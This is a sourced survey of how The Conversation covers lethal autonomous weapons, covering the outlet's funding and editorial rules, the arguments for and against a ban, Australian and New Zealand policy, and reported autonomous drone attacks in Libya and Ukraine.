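# The Conversation's coverage of lethal autonomous weapons and military AI

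## How The Conversation publishes academics on military AI

The Conversation is a non-profit network of news sites. Academics write its articles, professional journalists edit them, and anyone may read or republish them for free. Since at least 2015, its authors have written about military uses of artificial intelligence. Their subjects include "killer robots", the United Nations talks on regulating them, drone warfare, and the use of AI to choose targets in Gaza and Iran. Some articles explain a technology or a negotiation, while others argue for a policy, such as a ban.

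### The outlet and its money

The Conversation's first site opened in Melbourne in March 2011. According to its US edition, Andrew Jaspan founded it with support from the business strategist Jack Rejtman and the University of Melbourne's vice-chancellor, Glyn Davis. A British edition followed in 2013 and an American one in 2014, and others now exist in Africa, France, Canada, Indonesia, New Zealand, Spain and Brazil. Each edition has its own editor, who decides what to publish, but they all share a brand, a technology platform and a set of editorial rules. The British charity pays the Australian company a yearly licence fee of 11% of its previous year's costs, which came to £170,000 in the year to July 2025, according to The Conversation Trust (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025).

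Funding sources vary by region. Member universities provided £1.61 million of the British edition's £2.70 million income that year, about 60%, and The Conversation France's *Rapport d'impact 2025* (2025) gives the same share for its members' fees. In Australia and New Zealand, reader donations and foundations supplied 52% of funding in 2025, and universities and research partners supplied 39%, according to The Conversation's *Stakeholder Report 2025* (2025). Foundations are the largest funders of the US edition's $6.1 million budget. The institutions that employ the authors pay for a good part of the editing, but the network's rules reserve editorial decisions for its own staff.

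The audience figures come from the editions themselves and count page views or reads, not people. The most recent are for Australia and New Zealand. The Conversation's *Impact Report* (2026) gives an average of 10.4 million page views a month there for April to June 2026, and the report for January to March gave 14.7 million. The report for the last quarter of 2025 gives 33.8 million a month, but this does not fit the annual total and is more plausibly the sum for all three months. The British edition counted about 109 million reads in the year to July 2025. The US edition counted 119 million over twelve months in The Conversation's *2025 Impact Report* (2025), which calls them "readers" in its headline figure but defines the term as the number of times people read an article.

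None of this is broken down by subject, so nobody outside the organisation can tell how many people read the articles on military AI. According to the US report, after an article on how AI could change military command structures, the US Indo-Pacific Command and US Space Command invited its author to speak, and the piece circulated among Marine Corps generals. The report ends with an appeal for donations, and this one anecdote is weak evidence of influence, but it suggests that some of the readers are the people the articles are about.

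### From commission to publication

An article begins when an academic pitches an idea or when an editor sees something in the news and looks for a researcher who knows about it. The process then follows The Conversation's *Global Editorial Guidelines* (2021), apparently still the current edition.

The Conversation requires authors to work for, or have a formal connection to, an accredited university or research body, and they are generally at least doctoral candidates. They may write only on subjects in which they have significant research expertise, except in "exceptional circumstances". These rules allow academics who campaign to write about military AI, but exclude most serving officers, arms-company engineers and full-time campaigners unless they also hold an academic post.

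Authors must disclose any funding or affiliation that is relevant to the subject, or that a reader might think relevant. The declaration appears beside the article to inform readers. A conflict of interest does not usually prevent publication, but an editor who thinks it too serious should find a different author. Authors who hide something relevant risk being excluded in future.

The editor and author then work the draft into plain English. Staff check facts, and the lead author must approve the finished version, including the headline, pictures and captions. The edition's editor makes the final decision on whether to publish it. This process is stricter than that of many newspapers' opinion pages, but the guidelines do not require a second specialist to read the piece, as peer review would. This matters especially for military AI, because an international lawyer writing about autonomous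 weapons will have the required expertise in law but will usually also have to make claims about what the machines can do, which is outside that expertise.

When an article contains a mistake, the guidelines call for a prompt public correction and a notice to every republisher. Complaints go first to the editor who commissioned the article, who discusses them with the author. If the complainant is still unhappy, they can go to the edition's editor, who may refer the matter to the chair of an editorial board. The Conversation treats full retraction as a last resort, for legal problems, flaws too serious to correct, or some failures of internal procedure. The guidelines do not require anyone to update an article when later events make it out of date, so a 2018 article on the UN talks may describe only the situation at that time.

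### One side at a time

Three of the rules do a lot to shape the coverage. The first allows an article to argue for one position and leave out competing ideas if it does not selectively omit relevant facts. The second asks the editor to look for balance across articles "over an appropriate period of time", so no single article has to provide it. Under the third, The Conversation generally does not publish a piece that "simply attempts to rebut elements of a published piece". A critic is supposed to write an independent analysis of the same topic or use the comments, which are open only on selected articles and typically for 72 hours.

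An exchange from 2015 is an example both of balance across articles and of what the third rule now discourages. In late July the AI researcher Toby Walsh helped to publish an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. The philosopher Jai Galliott responded on The Conversation with "Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them". Walsh then replied on the same site with *We should not dismiss the dangers of 'killer robots' so quickly* (August 2015), which lists four of Galliott's arguments and responds to each in turn. The copy on the science news site Phys.org is dated 14 August.

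Neither article is balanced, and neither pretends to be. Read together they give a fair idea of the dispute. Walsh's piece also opens by saying that its author had helped to publish the letter, so readers knew they were hearing from a party to the argument. Under the 2021 guidelines an editor might well have turned it down, or asked for something less tied to Galliott's text. (The guidelines came six years later, so Walsh broke no rule in them.)

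Under this policy, a reader who finds one article through a search engine gets only one side. The site often has no direct reply to that article, and the reader has to look for the other side. A single article is therefore good evidence of its author's view, but not of what The Conversation's authors think in general.

### How an article travels

The Conversation reaches many of its readers through other outlets. More than 1,100 outlets republished articles from the Australian and New Zealand edition in 2025, and the Associated Press distributes the US edition's work to newsrooms every day. According to the US report, a story about a drug recall drew 1.7 million reads in under a week, over 80% of them on other outlets' sites.

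The Conversation's articles can be republished under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy them with attribution but forbids altered versions. Its *Republishing guidelines* allow changes for time, place and house style, but require the author's approval for more substantial edits and for translations. Republishers must credit the author, the author's institution and The Conversation, link back, and include an invisible one-pixel image that counts page views and records which site has the copy. A version of the rules from July 2026 is much the same, and an archived version from 2014 already prohibited editing.

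The rules do not ask republishers to carry the author's disclosure statement.

One example is an article by Ingvild Bode, then a senior lecturer in international relations at the University of Kent. After attending a UN meeting in Geneva, Bode argued for new international law to curb autonomous weapons. The university's repository has a record of the piece, Bode (2018), *AI has already been weaponised*, with its original headline and a deposit date of 6 September 2018. Copies of the text are on Drone Below, a drone news aggregator, as *AI Has Already Been Weaponised* (2018), and on The Next Web, a technology news site, as *AI has already been weaponized* (2018).

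| | Kent repository record | Drone Below | The Next Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of headline | "and it shows why we should ban 'killer robots'" | Same words | "that's why we need to ban 'killer robots'" |
| Date shown | 6 September 2018 (deposit) | 7 September 2018 | 25 September 2018 |
| Credit to author, university and The Conversation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Funding disclosure | Catalogue entry only | Missing | Missing |

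The Next Web changed some of the spelling to American, broke up a few paragraphs, put an advertisement for its newsletter in the middle and gave the article a slightly more forceful headline. The text is otherwise unchanged.

Someone who found only The Next Web's copy would date the article almost three weeks late, and Drone Below's suggested citation names Drone Below as the publisher. Both sites left out the disclosure statement without breaking the republishing rules, so a reader of either copy cannot tell whether Bode had declared any funding or had nothing to declare. This is a more serious loss than the date because the article takes a side on arms control. Drone Below's copy shows only where the text was republished and adds no support to Bode's claims.

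The Conversation promises to tell republishers about corrections, and its page counter helps it identify them. A blog that pastes in an article without the counter may never hear about a correction.

### What the topic pages can and cannot show

The Conversation's topic pages, which group articles by tag, are the obvious way to survey its coverage. One stored copy of the "Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems" page, *Artikel-artikel mengenai Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, comes from the site's Indonesian-language interface and shows items 21 to 40 of 40.

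The figure of forty is not an accurate count of The Conversation's articles on the subject, partly because the tag is applied loosely. Its page includes a piece on whether robot submarines could replace Australia's ageing fleet and a set of readers' questions about AI, and another copy of the same listing has articles on self-driving cars and a Star Wars film. There are also at least three overlapping tags, "killer robots", "autonomous weapons" and "lethal autonomous robots". An article urging Australia to take a stand against killer robots appears under several of them, while the "killer robots" tag also includes articles on an animated family film and video refereeing in football.

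Some entries look like duplicates. In an older copy from the US site, the same summary about an arms race that could be humanity's last appears twice. James Dawes, who writes on autonomous weapons, probably published two articles with the same opening under different headlines. One is still available on the robotics site Robohub as Dawes (2022), *UN fails to agree on 'killer robot' ban as nations pour billions*, and the other on a blog as *An autonomous robot may have already killed people*.

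The stored copies are also old. The US copy begins with articles about the AUKUS security pact and an Australian defence review, and none of its summaries mentions Gaza or Iran. Any estimate from these lists of the share of authors who favour a ban would be meaningless.

### Terms

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. One example is a munition that circles over an area and dives at whatever matches a stored radar signature. Diplomats at the UN talks call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, and headline writers call them "killer robots". A decision support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or plans to people, who formally make the decision. A program that puts a building on a list for an officer to approve is a decision support system, even if the officer approves everything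 on the list.

Autonomous weapons and decision support play different roles in the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks the target itself, while decision support helps to find and rank targets for a person who decides whether to strike. The two therefore call for different evidence. To establish that an autonomous attack took place, an investigator has to show that nobody intervened after activation, which may depend on which mode a drone was in. With decision support, everyone agrees that a person approved the strike, but they dispute how long the person had, what information was on the screen, and whether refusing was a real option. A particular worry here is automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves.

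Articles do not always separate autonomous weapons from decision support. Bode's article is about autonomous weapons, but one of its main concerns is with decision support, where drone operators already rely on opaque algorithms to propose targets and find those proposals hard to question.

Definitions of the weapons also vary, and the choice affects the argument. Dawes defines them as weapons that select and attack targets "without a human weighing in on those decisions". Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots: military powers stymie ban* (2021) defines killer robots as weapons that select and engage targets "without meaningful human control". The second definition might include a weapon whose operator presses a button without understanding the target. Walsh's open letter asked for a ban only on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control, which left out ship defences that shoot down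 incoming missiles. Authors who disagree about whether autonomous weapons already exist may just be using different definitions. A January 2023 article on The Conversation argued that a full ban was unrealistic partly because the lines between autonomous weapons, LAWS and killer robots were so blurred.

Meaningful human control is a disputed standard. Roughly, it requires a person to understand a use of force, exercise judgement about it and be able to stop it, rather than merely approve it. In a later Conversation article, which the South African site Stuff republished, Bode reported that the United States, Britain and many other states prefer to count human control across a weapon's whole life cycle, so decisions made long before an attack can count towards it. Bode wants the standard to preserve human judgement in each decision to use force.

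International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and take precautions to spare civilians. Its rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty framework for restricting particular kinds of arms. Since 2017 they have done so in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The CCW makes decisions by consensus, so a few states can block measures that the rest support. At the August 2018 meeting, almost certainly the one Bode attended, the United States and Russia blocked progress towards binding restrictions, as Klare (2018) reported in *U.S., Russia Impede Steps to Ban 'Killer Robots'*.

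## The arguments for and against banning autonomous weapons

On 28 July 2015, at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, the researchers Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. A day later, Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and 11,000 other people among the signatories. Max Tegmark's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, hosted the letter. The total on the letter's page, *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), later reached 34,378. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, listed The Conversation among the outlets that ran several articles for and against the ban that summer.

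Walsh wrote the first of these articles, The Conversation's *Open letter*, which reprints the letter's full text. In it, Walsh disclosed having signed the letter but not having helped to organise it. The institute's page also lists Walsh as the contact for journalists. Walsh acknowledged the organising role in later articles, admitting to having "helped put the letter together" in *Taking a stand against 'killer robots'* (2016) and to being "one of the organisers" in *Beware the Killer Robots* (2017).

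### An arms race in cheap weapons

The signatories' argument, which Walsh has repeated ever since, runs roughly like this:

1. If one major military power pushes ahead with AI weapons, an arms race is almost inevitable.
2. These weapons need no rare materials, so the race would end with cheap, mass-produced ones, "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".
3. Cheap weapons would reach terrorists, dictators and warlords, who could then kill on a large scale without an army.
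4. An international ban can prevent this, as bans have for other weapons.
5. So the UN should ban offensive autonomous weapons now.

The argument depends largely on the third step. Walsh (2021), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and World War III*, points out that anyone who wanted to do great harm used to need soldiers and had to persuade them to follow orders. With autonomous weapons, one programmer could control hundreds of drones without having to persuade anyone. Building a nuclear bomb takes a state's resources, skilled physicists and uranium or plutonium, but a drone swarm requires none of these, which is why Walsh calls autonomous weapons "perfect weapons of terror".

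In *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots*, Sean Welsh (2015) explains why he refused to sign. He argues that the AI arms race began in the 1940s with Alan Turing's codebreaking and never stopped. He concludes that AI researchers should stay in the field, find out whether machines can follow the laws of war, and let governments decide "on the basis of hard data derived from experiments". This is a reasonable answer to the first step, but it does little against the third, because giving the Australian army a weapon that follows the laws of war does not stop someone else from building one without the safeguards.

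Walsh has also had to give up part of the first step. The signatories wanted to prevent an arms race, but by 2017 Walsh wrote that one was already under way. He cited an $18 billion American weapons programme, "most" of it autonomous. James Dawes, a human rights scholar, later gave $18 billion as the American budget for autonomous weapons alone between 2016 and 2020. The two descriptions cannot both be right if they refer to the same money.

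### Does cheating defeat a treaty?

Two days after the letter, Galliott (2015), a former supporter of the campaign, argued against a ban in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them*. Galliott calls UN bans "virtually useless" because "bad guys" ignore them, and cites people who have lost legs to recently laid landmines as evidence. The conclusion follows only if a treaty does no good when some people break it, which Galliott does not state.

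Walsh denies that premise. Bans on biological weapons, blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in space have held, according to *We should not dismiss the dangers of 'killer robots' so quickly*, and stigma has limited the use of chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions even where states have breached the bans or stayed outside them. Terrorists would have to develop autonomous weapons themselves because no company would sell them any. Other states would not need the weapons to deter those that broke a ban. In *Regulating the Third Revolution in Warfare*, a book extract published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Walsh notes that nobody builds chemical weapons to deter chemical attacks, since armies have other ways to punish them.

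Walsh's favourite precedent is the ban on blinding lasers, which took effect in 1998. China and the United States had both developed these weapons, and today no arms company sells them, although eye surgeons use the same technology. The ban succeeded, but it was an easy case. Walsh calls autonomous weapons "a military dream" and does not suggest that any army felt that way about blinding lasers.

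It is harder to judge from landmines whether bans work. Walsh writes that 46 million have been destroyed since the 1997 treaty. The January 2023 article on The Conversation that called a full ban unrealistic stresses that the United States, China and Russia never joined, and that mines have killed or injured at least 5,000 people a year since 2015. (It also treats the 1997 treaty as covering cluster munitions, which states banned separately in 2008.) But the monitoring report it quotes describes more than a decade of falling casualties before that, and links the rise to increased conflict and improvised mines. Walsh predicted something similar under a ban on autonomous weapons, with terrorists making the weapons because they could no longer buy them. The rise in mine casualties also shows how much harm home-made weapons can do. Walsh himself estimates that a few lines of code would turn a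 self-driving car into a weapon, so having to develop the technology may not delay anyone for long.

Australia told the UN that a ban would require states to define limits on autonomy and verify compliance, and that this would be complex. Walsh replied in 2016 that almost no UN weapons ban has a compliance regime. That is true of the bans on blinding lasers and biological weapons, but the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors, and Walsh uses chemical weapons as his example of a weapon that states banned even though it is cheap. Stigma also depends on people finding out about violations. Blinding lasers leave blinded victims, but a drone that chose its own target may leave the same wreckage as one with a pilot.

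Cheating does not defeat the case for a treaty. The record suggests a ban would keep autonomous weapons out of arms catalogues and make some governments ashamed to use them. It gives much less reason to expect a ban to keep them from terrorists, the danger Walsh describes most vividly.

### Dignity, and machines that make fewer mistakes

Bonnie Docherty teaches law at Harvard and works for Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and was coordinating it in 2018. Docherty stated both the job and the campaign role in Human Rights Watch's *Ban killer robots to protect fundamental moral and legal principles* (2018), which also ran on The Conversation. The central argument does not depend on an arms race at all:

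1. Whoever decides to kill a person must be able to understand what that life is worth.
2. A machine cannot. It feels no compassion, and its algorithms turn people into numbers.
3. So a machine that chooses whom to kill violates the dignity of its targets, soldiers as well as civilians.
4. The Martens Clause, a rule dating from 1899, tells states to judge new weapons by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".
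5. Autonomous weapons fail that test, so states should ban them.

An artillery shell does not understand the value of life either, but Docherty would presumably answer that a person chose its target. Zena Assaad, an engineering lecturer at the Australian National University, says that people make the decision with AI weapons too, when they choose to use the system in a particular setting. The disagreement is then about what counts as deciding. A commander who sends a drone to hunt fighters across a town has decided to use force, but has not decided to kill the particular man it finds. Docherty's argument works only if the decision to kill a particular person matters morally in its own right.

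Walsh calls the claim that robots could be more ethical than people the "most interesting and challenging argument" for autonomous weapons, and the United States has made a version of it in Geneva. Docherty's first three steps do not depend on error rates, so machines that made fewer errors than soldiers would not refute them, but would make them harder to defend. If autonomous attacks killed half as many civilians, someone who opposed them on grounds of dignity would have to prefer the attacks that killed more, even though the additional victims also had dignity.

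Docherty avoids this choice by arguing that machines would also do worse. Docherty wrote in The Conversation in 2016 that proportionality requires a "reasonable" commander's judgement, which would be almost impossible to replicate because nobody could program a weapon for every situation in advance. That reason is weaker now, because current AI systems learn from examples and cope with many situations that no programmer anticipated. This does not show that they would judge proportionality well. GIGA, a German research institute, finds that they cannot yet match trained soldiers' professional judgement but may soon.

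Nor has anyone shown that machines do better. Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, disputes the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller's case for autonomous weapons, particularly the idea that they will target with unprecedented accuracy. Until there is good evidence of a large difference between humans and machines in either direction, the dignity argument is a sound reason for caution. If machines proved much safer for civilians, it would be hard to justify a ban on that argument alone.

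The appeal to public conscience is weaker. Docherty cites 26 governments, more than 160 religious leaders, thousands of scientists and several opinion polls. The 26 governments include China, which is also on Docherty's list of six countries developing the weapons. Docherty also treats support for "meaningful human control" as effectively support for a ban, though states mean very different things by that phrase.

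### Errors at scale, and nobody to blame

Dawes also argues that autonomous weapons could make mistakes on a larger scale than soldiers do. Both people and machines misidentify targets, but an algorithm deployed across a continent would repeat the same mistake everywhere. Dawes compares this to a "runaway gun" that keeps firing after the gunner releases the trigger. Software can fail this way even when it works as designed. For example, a system built for Pittsburgh hospitals mistakenly learned that asthma lowered the risk from pneumonia.

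If every copy of a system shares a fault, engineers can also correct it in every copy. Dawes answers that they often cannot tell why such a system failed. That is fair, but Dawes goes too far in writing that autonomous weapons have no safeguard "by definition", because a weapon that chooses its own targets can still have an off switch or a time limit.

Dawes also warns of two dangers from the spread of these weapons. Cheap ones would reach terrorists, as Walsh also argues, and expensive ones would make war more frequent, because a government that risks few of its own soldiers and can promise few civilian deaths has less reason to avoid war. But remotely piloted drones already keep their operators out of danger, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover them.

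The last danger is a gap in accountability, which Docherty also describes. Criminal law generally requires a guilty act and a guilty mind, but a soldier who launches an unpredictable weapon did not intend the massacre it causes and could not have stopped it. Docherty adds that American law shields most weapons manufacturers from lawsuits. War crimes could therefore occur without anyone being criminally responsible. In *The Misguided Effort to Regulate Military AI* (2026), Dear and Pacholska reply that people are responsible when they delegate lethal force to a machine, and that existing law already covers this. Bo, who is not enthusiastic about the weapons, also denies that such gaps are inevitable. Dawes's premise that the weapons are unpredictable supports their position, because a commander who releases such a weapon into a crowded town, knowing it is unpredictable, has arguably acted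 unlawfully before it fires. Responsibility is harder to assign for failures that nobody could have foreseen, but ordinary weapons produce those too.

In the 2018 article that The Next Web republished, Kent international relations scholar Ingvild Bode argues that existing air defences and drones are setting the standard for how much machines are allowed to do, while governments keep them out of the UN debate by calling them "semi-autonomous" or "legacy systems". Drone images have proved too poor to tell civilians from combatants reliably. Future autonomous aircraft will probably fly the same kinds of mission and so make the same mistakes, which Bode argues only new law can prevent.

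The drone strikes Bode has in mind are evidence of bad images and bad intelligence. Because they had human operators, they do not show that removing the operators would make things worse, except that nobody would be left to doubt the target. Bode's point about precedent is stronger. If governments may exclude every existing system from the discussion, they will be able to exclude future ones once they exist.

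### The gun on the ship

Galliott uses existing weapons to argue the opposite. The Australian navy has long had close-in weapon systems, guns that can find, track and shoot down an incoming missile without a person choosing the target. Galliott argues that these guns fit the open letter's definition of an autonomous weapon, yet nobody objects to them, because they fire far out at sea at things flying towards the ship. Galliott therefore considers existing laws that confine such weapons to narrow circumstances to be enough. Despite the headline, Galliott ends by asking for "more effective and practical regulation".

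Galliott also claims that no robot kills without human intervention, since people program and deploy it, and that the signatories are really afraid of sentient machines. Walsh easily answers the second claim, since the letter never mentions sentience. On the first, the two mean different things by intervention, which for Walsh must happen at the moment of attack.

Walsh replies that the ship's gun, of which the best-known model is the Phalanx, is defensive and the letter covers only offensive weapons. Walsh adds that landmines existed before states banned them, so a weapon's existence is no argument for keeping it. The second reply is right, but an example in Walsh's own article weakens the first. The article's example of a machine that kills without human intervention is the Samsung SGR-A1, a sentry gun on the border between North and South Korea. According to Walsh, in automatic mode it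 will kill anyone in the zone who does not clearly raise their hands. A border sentry is about as defensive as a weapon can be, so a ban on "offensive" weapons might well allow it. The January 2023 article predicted that armies would use this loophole.

Liivoja (2018) takes a middle position in *Why it's so hard to reach an international agreement on killer robots*, arguing that autonomy itself cannot be the problem because several weapons that have it have not caused much controversy. Navies have used guns like the Phalanx since the 1970s, and armies now protect bases with land versions. Other munitions are fired in the general direction of a target and use their own sensors to pick out individual targets. States therefore have to decide which kinds of autonomy are acceptable.

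Rain Liivoja doubts that states can easily define which autonomous weapons a ban would cover. Campaigners point out that states settled the details of the cluster munitions ban late, but those states could use technical features such as the number and weight of the bomblets. For autonomous weapons, nobody has agreed even on what to measure. Requiring human control doesn't solve the problem, because control can mean different things. If a person must choose each target in real time, the Phalanx fails the test. If a person must be able to call off the weapon until it hits, even a spear fails, because it can't be stopped once thrown. If programming the weapon beforehand counts as control, almost anything passes. Walsh predicted in 2016 that a consensus on the meaning of "meaningful" control would "undoubtably emerge". Ten years later, a contributor to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026)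 named states' reliance on that phrase as a major reason for the lack of agreement.

A better criterion is what the weapon is aimed at. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes this in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026). States would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly or behave unpredictably, and limit the rest by type of target, area, duration and scale of use. Owuamanam argues for a treaty along the same lines in *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026). This rule would prohibit the Korean sentry gun in automatic mode and the people-hunting quadcopters that the open letter gave as its example. It would still allow the Phalanx, so the existence of ship defences is not an objection to banning weapons aimed at people.

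It does defeat the case for banning everything that fits the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, but the ICRC does not ask for such a ban. The ICRC's proposal still leaves difficult cases. A munition that targets tanks also kills their crews, and a software update might turn a drone that targets vehicles into one that targets people.

### Australia and New Zealand

Walsh has spent years trying to change the Australian government's position. In 2016 Walsh called its role at the UN disappointing, and in 2017 described its diplomats as among the most resistant. Bode heard Australia speak in favour of autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2018. When Walsh wrote *Killer robots will be nothing like the movies show* in October 2022, the government had still not backed calls for regulation. Walsh believes the Australian public favours a ban, but the evidence Walsh gave in 2016 was the reaction of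 audiences at Walsh's own talks, who were not a random sample of the public.

In *What will Australia's pursuit of 'killer robots' do to the trans-Tasman alliance?*, Troath (2022) lists the Australian government's reasons for pursuing autonomous weapons as military advantage, saving lives and money. Australia has a small defence force and fears that it and the United States are losing their technological lead over China. It hopes that machines such as the Ghost Bat, an autonomous aircraft that flies alongside crewed ones, will let it do more with fewer people, and that other countries will buy them. Troath adds that none of these benefits is guaranteed.

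A survey in New Zealand gave firmer evidence of public feeling, showing widespread opposition to the weapons. In August 2021, Moses, Ford and Troath asked in *New Zealand could take a global lead* why the government had not joined the 30 states calling for a ban. They blamed its allies and its technology industry. The United States and Australia were building forces that fight together using autonomous systems, and a country that campaigned against them might be shut out of joint exercises. Moses and her colleagues saw little evidence that public opinion would change the government's mind.

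New Zealand's position changed just over three months later, when the disarmament minister, Phil Twyford, announced that the country would push for international law to ban and regulate autonomous weapons, as RNZ's *Government keen to play lead role in banning and regulating killer robots* reported. Human Rights Watch's *New Zealand Comes Off the Fence on Autonomous Weapons* (2021) attributes the change to eight years of pressure from a coalition of 11 local groups.

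Moses and colleagues were wrong about the announcement, but the alliance may still have influenced its content. The Australian government wants to ban systems that people cannot predict or control well enough to use lawfully and ethically. Troath thinks this description is so vague that it is hard to tell which systems it covers. Australia could claim that all of its own systems are controllable.

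The vagueness of New Zealand's policy matters more as its forces and Australia's grow closer. Moses and Troath (2023) urged New Zealand's leaders to check whether the military AI that Australia, Britain and the United States were testing together under AUKUS fitted the values behind Twyford's policy. Alexander Gillespie's *Anzac then and now* (University of Waikato, 2026) reports that Australia and New Zealand agreed in March 2026 to work towards a more integrated combat force, though New Zealand had still not committed to the part of AUKUS open to other partners. An integrated force would probably use Australian autonomous systems, and New Zealand's stated policy gives little idea of which ones New Zealand would refuse to fight beside.

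## Reported autonomous attacks and the UN talks

Two articles on The Conversation open with attacks in which autonomous weapons may have killed people. James Dawes began a 2021 article, part of a wider case for a ban, with the civil war in Libya. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, and Jessica Dorsey, who teaches law at Utrecht University, began theirs with a drone attack in Ukraine. It was published around 1 September 2026 and republished by Asia Times. Each article appeared around the time of a UN meeting in Geneva and uses the attack to argue that states are running out of time.

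### Libya, 2020

Dawes wrote, citing a UN report on Libya, that autonomous weapons "may have killed human beings for the first time ever last year". The weapon was probably the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries a bomb and uses AI to find and track targets. The article first came out in September 2021, so "last year" meant 2020. Dawes left the phrase unchanged in a December update, and Robohub's copy is dated January 2022, so its readers would probably think the attack happened in 2021.

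The UN's panel of experts on Libya was more definite than Dawes about the weapons. It described both remotely piloted drones and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 pursuing retreating troops, and said that the operators had programmed the autonomous ones to attack without a data link. But it did not identify anyone who died in an attack that no human directed, so the "may have killed" is Dawes's own inference, and a fair one. LSJ, an Australian magazine for lawyers, is less careful and cites the same report for the claim that attacks by autonomous weapons caused significant casualties.

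Nobody has publicly established whether the Kargu-2 attacked autonomously. A person can also fly the drone and choose its target, and the wreckage would look much the same.

### Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a group of about six Russian Molniya drones, which look like large model aeroplanes, flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One exploded and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reported their names the day after The New York Times published the story. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence behind it.

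People chose the petrol station and programmed the drone to fly there. It probably kept to its course by comparing the ground below with stored images of the terrain. On the final approach, the drone's AI was supposed to choose the precise target, most likely a propane tank, because its makers had trained it to recognise them. But the drone failed to get past a nearby building and exploded there.

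Schwarz and Dorsey write that the drone used AI "to decide where and when to strike". This overstates the AI's role, since people had already chosen the place. Their next paragraph correctly describes how the work was divided.

There is good evidence that nobody was steering the drones. They had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, according to Meduza, and none of the group was transmitting radio signals. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers inside were its Jetson Orin, a robotics module that costs a few hundred dollars. But a computer loaded with terrain images might only have been navigating. Ukrainian experts cite its code as evidence that it also chose targets, because they say the code lists the kinds of object it would attack. Ukraine is a party to the war, and outsiders have mostly had to rely on its experts' account of what the code does. Officials showed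 reporters two of the drones, but the Times article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed three people.

Even if the Ukrainian account is right in every detail, the software did not choose these victims. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously* (2026), the international lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", and also treats the attack as a reason for a treaty. The three people died because a drone hit the wrong thing, as people have died when older missiles went off course. The difference was that nobody could see people running for shelter and call the drone off, though it is unclear whether a Russian pilot would have done so.

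### Which attack came first?

Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, calls the Zaporizhzhia attack the first reported use of autonomous weapons against civilians, while accepting that the civilians were not the target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, made a narrower claim to the Times, that it was the first documented case of a *Russian* drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, also limits the claim to Russia, reporting that experts believe these were the first deaths it had inflicted without a human in the loop.

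Ukraine may have carried out an autonomous attack two years before the Russian one. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist about a one-off test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in 2024. Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front in what he called "Terminator mode", with no video and no link to an operator. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." Piloted drones flew over later, and their operators concluded that the ten had destroyed a truck and killed "a couple of soldiers".

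The claim that an AI killed people at its sole discretion comes from one man, Kokhanovskyy, who makes drones and was speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Tom's Hardware is generous in calling it the most compelling evidence yet of such a killing. Nobody watched the strikes, and something else could have killed the soldiers, who were at the front near Bakhmut. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) adds that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. However, Ukraine officially prohibits AI from taking over the final stage of an attack on people, so Kokhanovskyy was describing something his own government says it does not do. People rarely invent such claims about their own side, though he might have done so to sell drones.

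If the Libyan deaths happened as Dawes suspected, they were the first from an autonomous attack. Otherwise Bakhmut is the stronger candidate, and Zaporizhzhia is the first only for civilians. For an argument about urgency, the order hardly matters compared with the fact that both armies in Ukraine are now testing such weapons. Meduza reports that Russia has been testing them in Zaporizhzhia since May and that Ukraine has tested them in occupied Crimea, but that the only widespread use of machine vision so far has been to keep a drone on a target a person has already chosen.

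### What a treaty would prohibit

Schwarz and Dorsey support a two-part treaty, much like the one the ICRC proposes. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or are too unpredictable to control, and regulate the rest.

The first part would clearly prohibit the Bakhmut drones as Kokhanovskyy describes them. The Zaporizhzhia drone is a harder case because its makers trained it to attack fuel tanks. It would be prohibited only if states judged it too unpredictable. Otherwise it would fall under the rules for other weapons, and a limit on using them near civilians would presumably have kept it away from a city petrol station. Existing law may already have forbidden the attack. Luke Moffett argues that treating every fuel container as a target is probably already a war crime. If he is right, the attack is a weak example of a gap in the law. Bakhmut would have been a better example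 for Schwarz and Dorsey, who do not mention it.

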